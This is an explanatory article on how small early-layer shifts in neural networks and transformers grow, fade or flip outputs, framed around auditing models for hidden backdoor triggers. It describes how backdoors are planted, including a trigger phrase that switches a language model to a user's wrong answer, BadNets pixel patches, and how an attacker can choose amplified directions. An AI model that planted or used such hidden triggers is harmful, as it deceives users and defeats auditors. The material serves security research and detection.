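# How Small Early-Layer Biases Become Decisive Outputs in Deep Networks, and What This Means for Finding Hidden Triggers

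## What it takes for a small early shift to change a decision

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a long series of steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using stored numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. During training, software adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right.

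Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a small change near the start passes through the rest of the network. Sometimes the change dies out, and sometimes it grows until the network gives a different answer. This matters for security because someone who tampers with a model may need to alter very little in its first layers to plant a hidden behaviour, and an auditor then has to find that alteration among millions or billions of ordinary parameters.

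An early-layer bias is a small early shift that recurs in the same direction whenever some condition holds, unlike random noise. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* distinguishes two other senses of "bias", the social sense of prejudice or favouritism towards some people or things, and the bias parameter, which is the constant b in a formula such as y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Social bias is a separate subject, but a change to a bias parameter in an early layer does produce an early-layer bias, as can a change to the weights or a particular word in the input.

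### From layers to a final choice

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model with 24 layers and 896 numbers in each activation vector. Each vector is a point in a space of 896 dimensions, so a shift has a length and a direction, and both affect whether it changes the model's decision.

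Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, describe the steps. The vector starts as a numerical code for the token and its position. Attention units then add information from this position and earlier ones, and feed-forward units add the result of a computation on the current position alone. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the state after layer ℓ is

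h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

In this formula, each layer adds to the vector and never overwrites it. A shift that enters at the first layer is therefore still in the sum at the last layer, unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

At the end, the model multiplies its final vector by the unembedding matrix, a table with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product with each column is a logit, that token's raw score as a candidate for the next token. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes how a token's logit depends only on the final vector and that token's column. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Chat programs often draw the next token at random from these probabilities, but the simplest rule is to pick the token with the highest logit, and "decision" below means that choice.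 An image classifier ends the same way, with one logit for each class.

The logit margin is the gap between the highest logit and the second-highest. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, measure it as the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the wrong classes, which is the same whenever the network is right. If the margin is small, a slight change in the logits can change the decision.

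### Backdoors, triggers and attack success

A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular condition, the trigger, activates it. Khilar (2026) gives a simple example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. An attacker trains a small language model to answer questions about capitals correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. But in a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and makes the user's suggestion the target answer. After training, adding the phrase switches the model's answer from Lima to Quito. Without the phrase, the model behaves normally, so a tester would have to guess it to see anything wrong.

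The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives a square of white pixels as an example of a *backdoor pattern*, or trigger, for images. The institute's survey, NIST (2025), identifies BadNets, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017, as the first attack to plant a backdoor through training data. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images with a class of their choosing. The survey also covers attacks that modify the finished model directly, without changing the training data.

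A backdoor's performance is measured by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the intended output, and by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model still gets right. What counts as success depends on the attacker's aim. Khilar counts agreement with the user's wrong answer, while *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any harmful request that the model fails to refuse. A working backdoor of Khilar's kind has a success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. An attack that ruined clean accuracy would be of little use because the owner would notice.

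### The flip condition

Suppose the residual stream at an early layer is h, and something shifts it by a small vector d. All the later layers together, with the final normalisation included, turn h into the final vector F(h). For a small enough shift one can replace this complicated function by a straight-line estimate:

F(h + d) ≈ F(h) + Jd.

J is the Jacobian of the later layers, a table of the rates at which each number in the final vector changes with each number in the early vector.

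Now take the unembedding column of the leading token, subtract the column of the runner-up, and call the result u, the readout direction. The margin m is the product u·F(h), so the shift changes the gap between the two logits by u·Jd. The runner-up overtakes the leader when

u·Jd < −m.

The change must be negative and larger in magnitude than the margin. Every other token has an inequality of the same form, with its own column and its own gap to the leading token, and the decision flips if any of them holds.

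It helps to split the change into factors. Write the gain as the length of Jd divided by the length of d: the factor by which the later layers enlarge or shrink this particular shift. The change in the gap is then

length of u × length of d × gain × cosine of the angle between Jd and u.

The table uses invented numbers, with u of length 1.

| Length of shift | Gain | Cosine | Margin | Change in gap | Result |
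|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | −1 | 2 | −0.5 | no flip |
| 0.01 | 300 | −1 | 2 | −3 | flip |
| 0.01 | 50 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | flip |
| 0.01 | 300 | −0.03 | 2 | −0.09 | no flip |

The shift has the same length in every row, so length alone doesn't determine whether the decision changes. The cosine in the last row is not unusual, since two random directions in 896 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value. A shift can therefore be three hundred times longer when it reaches the output and still not change the decision.

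Evans and Tanner prove a condition of the same form for compression that removes the weakest components of the last weight matrix. The class flips when the resulting loss of margin exceeds the original margin. They also identify two cases in which the removal has no effect: when the input to that matrix has no component along the removed directions, and when the difference between the two classes has none. The corresponding cases for an activation shift are a shift that the later layers cancel completely (Jd = 0) and a shift that is not cancelled but ends up at right angles to u.

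### Gain, alignment and margin

Gain builds up layer by layer. In a network whose layers add to a running vector, J is a product with one factor per later layer, and each factor is the identity plus that layer's rates of change. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AG-REPA*, write out this product for an audio generator and note that it "may amplify, preserve, or attenuate" an early shift. They add that this does not prove that early layers are always more sensitive. Small differences per layer compound quickly. Over 24 layers, an average stretch of 1.18 per layer gives a gain of about 50, 1.27 gives about 300, and 0.9 shrinks the shift to 8 per cent of its length. For networks with random weights, theory can predict the rate of growth or decay.

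Gain also varies widely between directions within a single network. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that in a classifier of small colour images, whose input has 3,072 numbers, typically only 10 to 15 directions of change have a clearly non-zero effect on the layer before the output. A random shift has only about 7 per cent of its length in 15 such directions. These results are for the input of an image classifier, and the count for an early layer of a language model may well differ. But they suggest why the effects of random disturbances are a poor guide to the effects of deliberate ones.

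A shift with high gain must also reach the output in a direction that affects the score. Tanyel and Ayvaz, who study how to measure the effect of changing a model's internal state, give a two-dimensional example. Suppose the state moves by (1, 0). If the output score responds to the two coordinates at rates (1, 1), the score changes by 1. If the rates are (0, 1), the state has moved just as far, but the score does not change because it does not depend on the coordinate that moved. An auditor may therefore find a conspicuous difference in activations that is harmless, or overlook a subtle one that lies exactly in the direction that affects the score.

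The worst direction is easy to find on paper. Since u·Jd equals (Jᵀu)·d, the shift that lowers the margin fastest points opposite to Jᵀu, and the shortest shift that reaches a tie has length

m / |Jᵀu|.

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives this ratio for changes to the input. *Neural Expansion* first subtracts an allowance for the error of the straight-line estimate from the margin, which turns the ratio into a guarantee for any one direction. With a margin of 2 and |Jᵀu| equal to 300, a shift of 0.0067 is enough to change the decision.

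The margin in the numerator varies by input, so the same shift can flip the decision on some inputs and not others. When a backdoor is meant to change a single choice, its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the shift overcomes the margin. An input with a large margin can still be easy to flip. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the logit margin, a gap between outputs, from the distance an input must travel before the decision changes. An input with a margin of 0.3 and |Jᵀu| of 10 is 0.03 away from a tie, more than four times as far as the previous paragraph's input, which has a margin of 2.

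### Thresholds, where the straight-line estimate fails

The derivation assumed that the later layers respond in proportion to the shift, but many of their parts do not. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for every negative input and passes positive inputs through unchanged. If its input is slightly below zero, its rate of change is zero and it contributes nothing to J, yet a small shift can push the input above zero and make the unit produce an output.

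Attention has a similar switch. An attention head scores each position it can draw on and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, if the other scores stay fixed, a position with a small weight α gets a large weight only once its score has risen by about log(1/α). For a position with a thousandth of the head's attention, log(1/α) is about 6.9. A rise of 3 in its score brings the weight to 2 per cent. A rise of 7 brings it to 52 per cent, where a straight-line estimate would give 0.8 per cent. The information at that position then enters the residual stream at about half strength.

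A slight early shift must still be amplified along the direction this head responds to before it can produce a rise of 7. The head's output barely changes until the rise reaches the threshold, then the head abruptly passes on different information. *AtP* (2024) found that straight-line estimates miss many real effects for this reason, especially when a head's attention is already close to all or nothing.

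Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how far off the straight-line estimate can be. They used activation patching, which replaces one internal activation with its value from a run on a slightly different prompt, and compared the true change in the output with the estimate. Across fourteen combinations of task and model, with models of up to 9 billion parameters, the average error for the five components with the largest effects was between about 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, a small, older language model, the estimate understated the effect of one attention head by a factor of 4.4.

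Most of the error came from the nonlinear response of the downstream layers, and very little was visible at the changed component. Corrections based on that component's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. An auditor therefore cannot tell from an early layer alone whether the straight-line estimate holds for a shift there. The shifts tested were fairly large, equal to the full difference between two prompts, and the leading error term shrinks with the square of the shift. The flip condition is therefore more reliable for a shift of length 0.01, provided that no threshold lies close by. Nonlinearity can also dampen a shift, as in the stable regions of trained transformers, where small changes barely alter the output.

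The evidence covers some of these routes better than others. The theory of random networks deals with gain. Rounding errors are not deliberately directed, so a decision that flips because of one suggests high gain or a thin margin. The builder of a backdoor, however, can choose the direction of the shift and need not rely on luck for alignment. Thresholds are the hardest to study from outside the model, and the best evidence on them comes from tracing a trigger through a particular model's attention heads.

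## Theory of random networks: when differences grow or fade with depth

Theory can predict whether a small early difference grows or fades with depth, and how fast, in networks with random weights. Every network has random weights before training. In a wide layer the randomness averages out, so a few equations can describe how the activations change from one layer to the next. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) derived these equations in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, and later work builds on them. The equations form a mean-field theory, which replaces the individual units of a layer with their average behaviour.

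Poole and colleagues studied plain networks with no residual stream. Each layer multiplies the incoming activations by a weight matrix, adds one bias parameter per unit and applies a function φ to each result. Their main example of φ is tanh, an S-shaped curve that is steep near zero and flattens towards −1 and 1. The weights come from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the previous layer. The bias parameters come from a bell curve with variance σ_b². For a given φ, σ_w and σ_b determine how a typical network of this kind behaves.

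### Two recursions and a growth factor

The first equation follows the length of a single activation vector. Let q(ℓ) be the mean squared value that the units of layer ℓ receive before they apply φ. Each unit adds up many independent random terms, so these values follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance q(ℓ). Averaging over that curve gives

q(ℓ) = σ_w² · E[φ(√q(ℓ−1) · z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over it. Repeating the step drives q towards a fixed value q*, often within four layers, so long and short inputs soon produce activations of the same length.

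The second equation follows two inputs at once. Let c be the correlation between their activations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Once both lengths have settled,

c(ℓ) = (σ_w² · E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*,

where u₁ and u₂ are normal variables with variance q* and correlation c(ℓ−1). The two inputs could be the same sentence with and without a trigger. The mean squared difference between their activations is 2q*(1 − c), so 1 − c measures how much of the trigger's effect is left at a given layer.

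Two identical inputs have c = 1 at every layer. What happens to two nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the second recursion at c = 1, which is

χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* · z)²].

Here φ′ is the slope of φ. A small shift passes through φ, which multiplies each component by the local slope, and then through the weights, which on average multiply its squared length by σ_w². So χ is the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small random shift. The length grows by a factor of √χ per layer, and the typical gain over L layers is χ^(L/2).

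### Order, chaos and fifty layers

When χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where the activations for any two inputs become more similar with depth and c approaches 1. When χ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs move apart until c settles at a lower value, c*. The settings with χ = 1 form the critical line between the phases, also known as the edge of chaos. Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the separation may stop long before c reaches c*, which is why Poole and colleagues use the term "transient chaos".

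Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned χ into a depth scale. In the ordered phase, 1 − c shrinks as e^(−ℓ/ξ), with

1/ξ = −log χ.

After ξ layers, about 37 per cent of the initial 1 − c remains. This depth scale is 4.5 layers for a network with χ = 0.8 and about 50 for one with χ = 0.98, and it grows without limit as χ approaches 1. The length of a difference depends on the square root of 1 − c, so the length takes twice as many layers to shrink by the same proportion.

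The table applies the rule χ^(L/2) to a network of 50 layers.

| χ | Growth in length per layer | Growth in length over 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.894 | 0.004 |
| 0.98 | 0.990 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 1.02 | 1.010 | 1.64 |
| 1.20 | 1.095 | 95 |

With χ = 1.2, a small difference grows to about 95 times its original length over the 50 layers, and with χ = 0.8 it shrinks to about 0.4 per cent of that length. Growth per layer differs by less than a quarter between the two networks, but the difference at the output is about 25,000 times larger in the first.

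The factor of 95 applies only while the difference stays small. A shift one thousandth of the activation's length grows to about a tenth of that length. Multiplying a shift ten times larger by 95 would give 95 per cent of the length, but growth is no longer proportional at that size. The difference levels off at a value set by c*. This value is at most √2 times the activation's length if c* is zero or positive. In a sufficiently deep chaotic network, even rounding errors would grow to this value.

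On the critical line, small shifts keep their length on average, to a first approximation. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2025) shows that larger differences still fade there, but slowly, with 1 − c falling in inverse proportion to depth. The paper also tests how wide a layer must be for the theory to hold. Very narrow tanh networks were in the ordered phase at every weight variance tested, and chaos appeared only with more units. At 50 units per layer, the growth rate was already close to the prediction for infinite width. Language models have hundreds or thousands of units per layer, so width is unlikely to be the theory's main weakness when applied to them.

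### Stretching an activation and turning it

Even in a random network, what happens to a shift depends on its direction. A shift along the activation vector changes only the vector's length, and the first recursion soon removes that change. A shift at right angles to the vector turns it, so the second recursion applies. In simulations by Poole and colleagues, lengths took about four layers to approach their final value, while correlations took about 20.

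Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, give changes in an activation's length and direction separate growth factors, with χ as the factor for direction. They also show that how length changes with depth depends on the activation function φ. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so a ReLU network with suitable weights and no bias parameters carries a change of length through any number of layers. In tanh networks at the corresponding setting, activations gradually shrink with depth. Swish and GELU, two smooth relatives of the ReLU, increase very small activations until they reach a fixed size. An early shift that only scales the activation can therefore disappear in one architecture and persist in another.

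### Why shared bias parameters favour order

The bias parameters are random but the same for every input, so they add the same vector to the activations of any two inputs and make them more alike. Suppose the weights alone would give two activations a mean square of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the bias variance σ_b² is 0.5. The shared vector adds 0.5 to both the numerator and the denominator of the correlation, raising it from 0.5 to 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

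Adding the same vector to the two activations leaves the distance between them unchanged. The distance shrinks at the next step because the bias parameters have increased q and moved many units onto the flat parts of tanh, which lowers the average slope and therefore χ. Without bias parameters, a tanh network crosses from order to chaos at σ_w = 1. At σ_b = 0.3, Tamai and colleagues put the crossing at about σ_w = 1.396, so the weights must be considerably larger before differences start to grow.

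An attacker who alters a bias parameter in the first layer also adds the same vector for every input. This alone creates no difference between triggered and ordinary inputs in that layer. It can move units closer to or further from a threshold, and so change how strongly later layers respond to the trigger. But some other part of the network has to make the effect of the shift depend on the trigger, or the altered behaviour would also appear on ordinary inputs.

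### Networks that train start near the critical line

Schoenholz and colleagues trained plain networks of many depths on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The networks learned only when their depth was not much greater than ξ. Training relies on an error signal that travels back from the output to the first layer, and its squared size also changes by a factor of χ per layer. The signal therefore fades before it reaches the early layers in the ordered phase and grows exponentially in the chaotic phase.

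A very deep plain network can therefore learn only if it starts near the critical line, where an average early shift reaches the output at roughly its original size. Training the first layers requires the output to be somewhat sensitive to them, because a weight that has no effect on the output receives no error signal. An auditor should expect some early shifts to affect the output in every working network, with or without a backdoor.

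In this theory, dropout, a training method that switches off random units, removes the critical line. Two copies of the same input lose different units, so c does not stay at 1 from one layer to the next, and ξ is finite at every setting.

### Residual connections slow the growth

Transformers add each layer's output to a running vector, which changes the arithmetic. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, extended the theory to random networks of this kind. In their simplest version, the squared length of a small shift grows in each layer by

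1 + σ_w² · E[φ′(√q · z)²].

The 1 comes from the running vector, so the factor is never below 1 and the absolute size of a shift cannot shrink on average.

With tanh, growth also slows with depth. Each layer adds about the same amount to the running vector's squared length, so q grows in proportion to depth. As q grows, more units end up on the flat parts of tanh, and the second term of the factor falls roughly as 1/√ℓ. Over L layers, these terms add up to a multiple of √L, so the squared length of the shift grows exponentially in √L. Making the network four times deeper then doubles the exponent, whereas in a plain chaotic network it would quadruple it. The squared distance between two inputs already far apart grows even more slowly, in proportion to depth.

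The ReLU is an exception, because growth never slows. Its slope is either 0 or 1, so the average squared slope stays at one half however large the activations become. In residual networks with a second weight matrix of variance σ_v² in each layer, the growth factor is 1 + σ_v²σ_w²/2. Yang and Schoenholz simulated a case where this factor is about 2.27, and after around 100 layers the numbers became too large for the computer to store.

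But the activations in such a ReLU network grow at the same exponential rate, and the angle between any two of them slowly shrinks. The difference between two inputs becomes very large in absolute terms but shrinks relative to the activations. Relative size is more informative for a transformer, because its final normalisation rescales the last vector to a standard length before the logits are computed. The model of Yang and Schoenholz has no normalisation, so we cannot use it to determine how the two effects combine in a transformer.

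### Where the normalisation sits

Layer normalisation rescales an activation vector to a standard length. In the original Post-LN transformer, the network normalises the residual stream after each sublayer (an attention or feed-forward unit) adds its output. In the Pre-LN design, each sublayer instead takes a normalised copy of the stream as input, and the stream itself keeps growing.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, asked how much the output of an untrained transformer changes after a small random change to its weights. Their estimate for the squared output change is a constant times the sum, over all sublayers, of the share that each sublayer contributes to the stream at the point where it adds its output. In a Pre-LN transformer with sublayers of equal strength, the tenth sublayer contributes a tenth of the stream so far and the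 hundredth contributes a hundredth. The sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

grows like log N. In a Post-LN transformer the stream returns to standard length each time, so every new sublayer contributes the same share and the sum grows like N. Going from 12 sublayers to 100 multiplies the squared output change by about 1.7 in the Pre-LN design and by about 8 in the Post-LN design.

Liu and colleagues tested both laws on untrained models, and each fitted with an R² of 0.99 (R² is the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for). When they replaced the random changes with actual training steps, R² fell to 0.75, but Post-LN outputs still moved far more than Pre-LN outputs. Post-LN models also failed to train in seven of 15 combinations of settings, while Pre-LN models trained successfully in all 15.

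These results concern noise in the weights of all layers at once, so they do not directly give the gain of a single early shift, but the terms of the sum do show how much the early layers contribute. In a Pre-LN transformer with 100 sublayers, the first ten account for about 56 per cent of the total, compared with 10 per cent in a Post-LN transformer. Random changes to the first layers therefore make up a larger share of the total in Pre-LN, even though it is the more stable design overall.

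*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) addresses the effect of a single early shift more directly, by analyzing the Jacobian from an earlier layer to a later one. In a Pre-LN transformer, each feed-forward layer multiplies the squared size of a small shift by 1 + k/q, where k is a constant set by the weight variances and q is the mean squared activation. Because q grows in proportion to depth, the shift grows as a power of depth.

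In a network with only feed-forward layers, if the stream starts at q = k and each layer adds k, the factors are 1 + 1/1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/3 and so on. Their product over 50 layers is 51, so the shift becomes about seven times longer. But the squared length of the stream also grows 51-fold, and the final normalisation divides this growth out, so the shift is the same size relative to the stream at the end as at the start. Attention makes the stream grow faster but, in the simplified version of Alekseev's equations, does not enlarge the shift, so the shift's relative size slowly falls.

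Alekseev compared the predictions with measurements from an untrained image transformer of 128 blocks, each a pair of attention and feed-forward layers. For shifts that start in the middle or later blocks, predicted and measured growth typically differed by a factor of less than 1.25. The predictions were less accurate for the first blocks, which matter most for early-layer biases. Some recent designs replace layer normalisation with a tanh-like function applied to each number separately. In these designs, the 1/q in the growth factor becomes 1/√q, and differences again show the faster growth that Yang and Schoenholz found for tanh.

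### Attention and the difference between tokens

Unlike plain networks, transformers use attention to mix information across token positions. Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, treat the activation at each position as a particle that moves from layer to layer. Attention replaces each particle with a weighted average of all of them, which pulls them together. In a random transformer with attention alone, they end up on a single line. Feed-forward layers can push them apart again. The activations either collapse onto a line (order) or spread out until all of them are equally far from one another (chaos), depending on the weight variances and the strength of the residual connections.

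In a plain network, χ determines both whether differences between inputs grow and whether the backward error signal grows. For transformers, Cowsik and colleagues derive separate growth rates for the angles between tokens and for the error signal, each with its own critical line. All four combinations of growth and decay occur, so the tokens in a random transformer can become more alike while the output becomes more sensitive to early activations. A trigger that occupies one position among many may become less distinct as the tokens converge, but it could still have a large effect on the output.

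### Average directions and chosen ones

All these growth rates are averages over random weights, so they can hide much faster growth along the one direction that a backdoor's builder may choose. Suppose a layer acts on 1,000 directions, multiplying one of them by 10 and leaving the others unchanged. The squared length of a random shift then grows on average by a factor of (100 + 999)/1,000, or about 1.1. If the next layer does the same to an unrelated direction, the factor over the two layers is about 1.2. But if both layers amplify the same direction, a shift along it becomes 100 times longer.

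The mean-field theory assumes that each layer has independent random weights, which makes such a coincidence unlikely. Training adjusts all layers together and can produce it. Similarly, a shift in a random network typically reaches the output almost at right angles to the readout direction, but training can align the two.

The theory has successfully predicted how well training works. Cowsik and colleagues could use their two growth rates to predict the final test loss, a measure of error on new examples, before training began. Lesser and Chowdhury built networks that mix tanh and Swish units and found the best test results near the mixture their theory predicts to be critical. These results don't show that the growth factor at the start of training still describes how a small shift changes with depth after training.

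Farid (2026) found in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that training two small language models made each layer stretch its most sensitive direction much more, while these directions became less aligned from one layer to the next.

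## Measurements in trained transformers: how a shift is carried, diluted or restored

The theory describes networks with random weights, and training changes those weights. To see how a small early shift affects a trained language model, researchers alter an activation near the first layer and record what changes later in the network. In some experiments the output barely changes until the alteration reaches a certain size and then jumps, while in others it changes in proportion to the alteration from the start. The results differ mostly because the experiments used shifts of different sizes and directions and measured different things.

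### Dilution in a growing stream

An early shift stays in the residual stream, but the stream's vector grows longer as later layers add to it. Suppose a shift has length 1 where the stream has length 10, and no later layer responds to it. By the time the stream has length 100, the shift's share has fallen from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. After the final normalisation, the shift's effect on the logits depends on this share. The Pre-LN design also normalises the input to every attention and feed-forward unit, so the shift shrinks there in the same way.

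Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured this growth in Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The average length of the stream rose from 25.9 at layer 2 to 131.9 at layer 28, about 6 per cent per layer.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write out what normalisation does to a small shift. It removes the part of the shift that points along the activation itself and divides the rest by

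S = length of the stream / √(number of dimensions).

Phi-2 has 2,560 dimensions, so S is about 0.51 at layer 2 and 2.6 at layer 28. Ignoring the learned scale factors that follow, normalisation nearly doubles a sideways shift at layer 2 but cuts the same shift to 38 per cent of its length at layer 28. A shift that never grows therefore affects the inputs of the late layers about five times less than those of the early ones.

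To keep its share, the shift in the first example would have to grow from length 1 to length 10. This can happen if later layers respond to it by adding more in the same direction. An example occurs naturally in Phi-2, where the average of the residual stream over many texts is not zero, so activations on ordinary text share a common component. Tuomi found that this component stays between 33 and 44 per cent of the stream's length from layer 2 to layer 28, because the layers in between keep adding to it. The first layer is the largest and steadiest contributor and supplies 28 per cent of the component at layer 8.

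The common component sets the hidden units' activation thresholds. The typical hidden unit in Phi-2's feed-forward layers is active at fewer than 8 per cent of token positions. In the middle layers, the common component suppresses the units with about 50 times the effect of their bias parameters. When Tuomi removed it at layer 10, the share of units with an output above 0.5 rose about ninefold, from 1 per cent. Removing a component of equal length in a random direction had very little effect.

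In Tuomi's measurements at layer 6, removing the whole component changed the output thirty times as much as removing half, with a KL divergence of 1.43 against 0.047. KL divergence is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and, for small changes, grows with the square of the change, so removing the whole component should have had only four times the effect. The larger increase is what one would expect if many units cross their thresholds together. Random noise along the common direction also changed the output 8 to 42 times as much as equally strong noise in a random direction. An early shift along this direction can therefore affect thousands of units at once, even if it is too small to stand out in the stream.

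### Which layers change the stream most

How far a shift can grow also depends on how much each layer adds to the residual stream. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the residual stream it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, most steeply for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

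The direction of the outputs changed at the same point. After the first few layers, most layers in the first half produced outputs that pointed partly against the existing stream, which erases some of its content. Layers in the second half mostly strengthened what was already there. An early shift is therefore most exposed to erasure in the first half, which is also when the most layers remain to build on it.

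Csordás and colleagues then ran the model with one layer left out and compared every later layer's output with that of a normal run. Leaving out a layer in the first half changed the later outputs considerably, while leaving out one in the second half changed them little, even though it affected the final prediction about as much. The late layers appear to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another, so a shift that first appears there has few steps left in which to compound.

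Another test skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on these later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. This matters for a trigger at the start of a long prompt because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, only the last position has access to the whole input when the model predicts the next token. In a model like Llama 3.1 70B, information about the trigger would mostly have to move to later positions within the first half of the layers. The main measurements used only ten mathematical word problems, but Csordás and colleagues report supporting results for other Llama and Qwen models.

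### How layers offset one another

Later layers can also counteract a change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers from a language model and found that another layer then changed its output to compensate. They also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the leading token. If removing an attention layer weakens that token and the feed-forward layers then subtract less from its score, the token regains part of its lead.

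This self-repair is common but unreliable. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes, then ran the models on text like their training data. On average, the later components restored only part of each head's direct effect on the output. Repair varied greatly between prompts, and on some the later components overcorrected.

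Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the final normalisation. If removing the head's output makes the stream vector shorter, normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. This rescaling depends on the vector's length, not on whthe change is harmful, so it works without detecting an error. They traced another part to small sets of neurons that erase less when the head is missing.

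*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions how much of the observed compensation is repair. Researchers remove a component by setting its output to zero or to its average. These methods change the output by different amounts, sometimes beyond the range that ordinary text produces. The apparent repair may therefore depend on the size of the change (the "dose"), and experiments that remove a whole component are weak evidence about a slight early shift.

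In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead studied models running normally, with nothing removed. They recorded the vector each layer adds to the stream over about 100,000 tokens and compared the directions of these vectors in neighbouring layers. In five of seven model families, the average cosine was about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, this means the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first wrote. By comparison, two unrelated directions in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional stream would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value.

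Training produces the pattern. In the open model OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5 per cent of training and visible after 21 per cent. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The next layer also completely cancelled changes in some directions and reinforced changes in a smaller set of other directions.

A proportional correction removes the same fraction of a small shift as of a large one, so it can explain why a shift shrinks but not why the output stays flat up to a certain point and then jumps. Patrawala and colleagues also found no such correction in GPT-2 or the Phi models, yet other researchers have found flat regions in both, which suggests that the flat regions have a separate cause.

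### Flat regions and sharp boundaries

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested what lies between two ordinary activations. They took the activation after the first layer at the last token of a prompt, A, and the corresponding activation for a second prompt, B. They then replaced A with

A + α(B − A),

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and ran the remaining layers each time. At α = 0 the model runs normally, and at α = 1 the last token's activation comes entirely from the other prompt. For each α they measured how far the final vector had moved, as a fraction of the distance it moves at α = 1.

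In one pair, the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The model's top predictions were "quiet" and "a", respectively. As α rose, the final vector hardly moved at first, jumped within a narrow range of α, then hardly moved again. The gap between the logits of the two predicted tokens followed a similar curve. This matters because a jump in the final vector alone might not have affected which token the model predicted.

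Pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both activations lie in the same stable region, with no boundary between them. The graphs show relative distances, so a straight line can still represent a small total change.

The main experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books and covered OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Jumps were steeper in larger models. They also steepened during training, and in OLMo the steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. Before training, the curves were close to straight, so a random transformer of the same design lacks the flat regions, and a theory of random weights would not have revealed them.

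Janiak and colleagues saw similar behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Gemma lacks clear flat regions even though it is one of the five families in which neighbouring layers correct each other, and GPT-2 and Phi have flat regions without that correction. It is therefore unlikely that one simply causes the other.

*Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) examines where the flat stretches come from in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. Each layer flattened the curve a little more at its ends and steepened it in the middle. How sharp the curve became depended mainly on the number of layers between the altered activation and the point of measurement, so the combined effect is strongest for a shift in the earliest layers.

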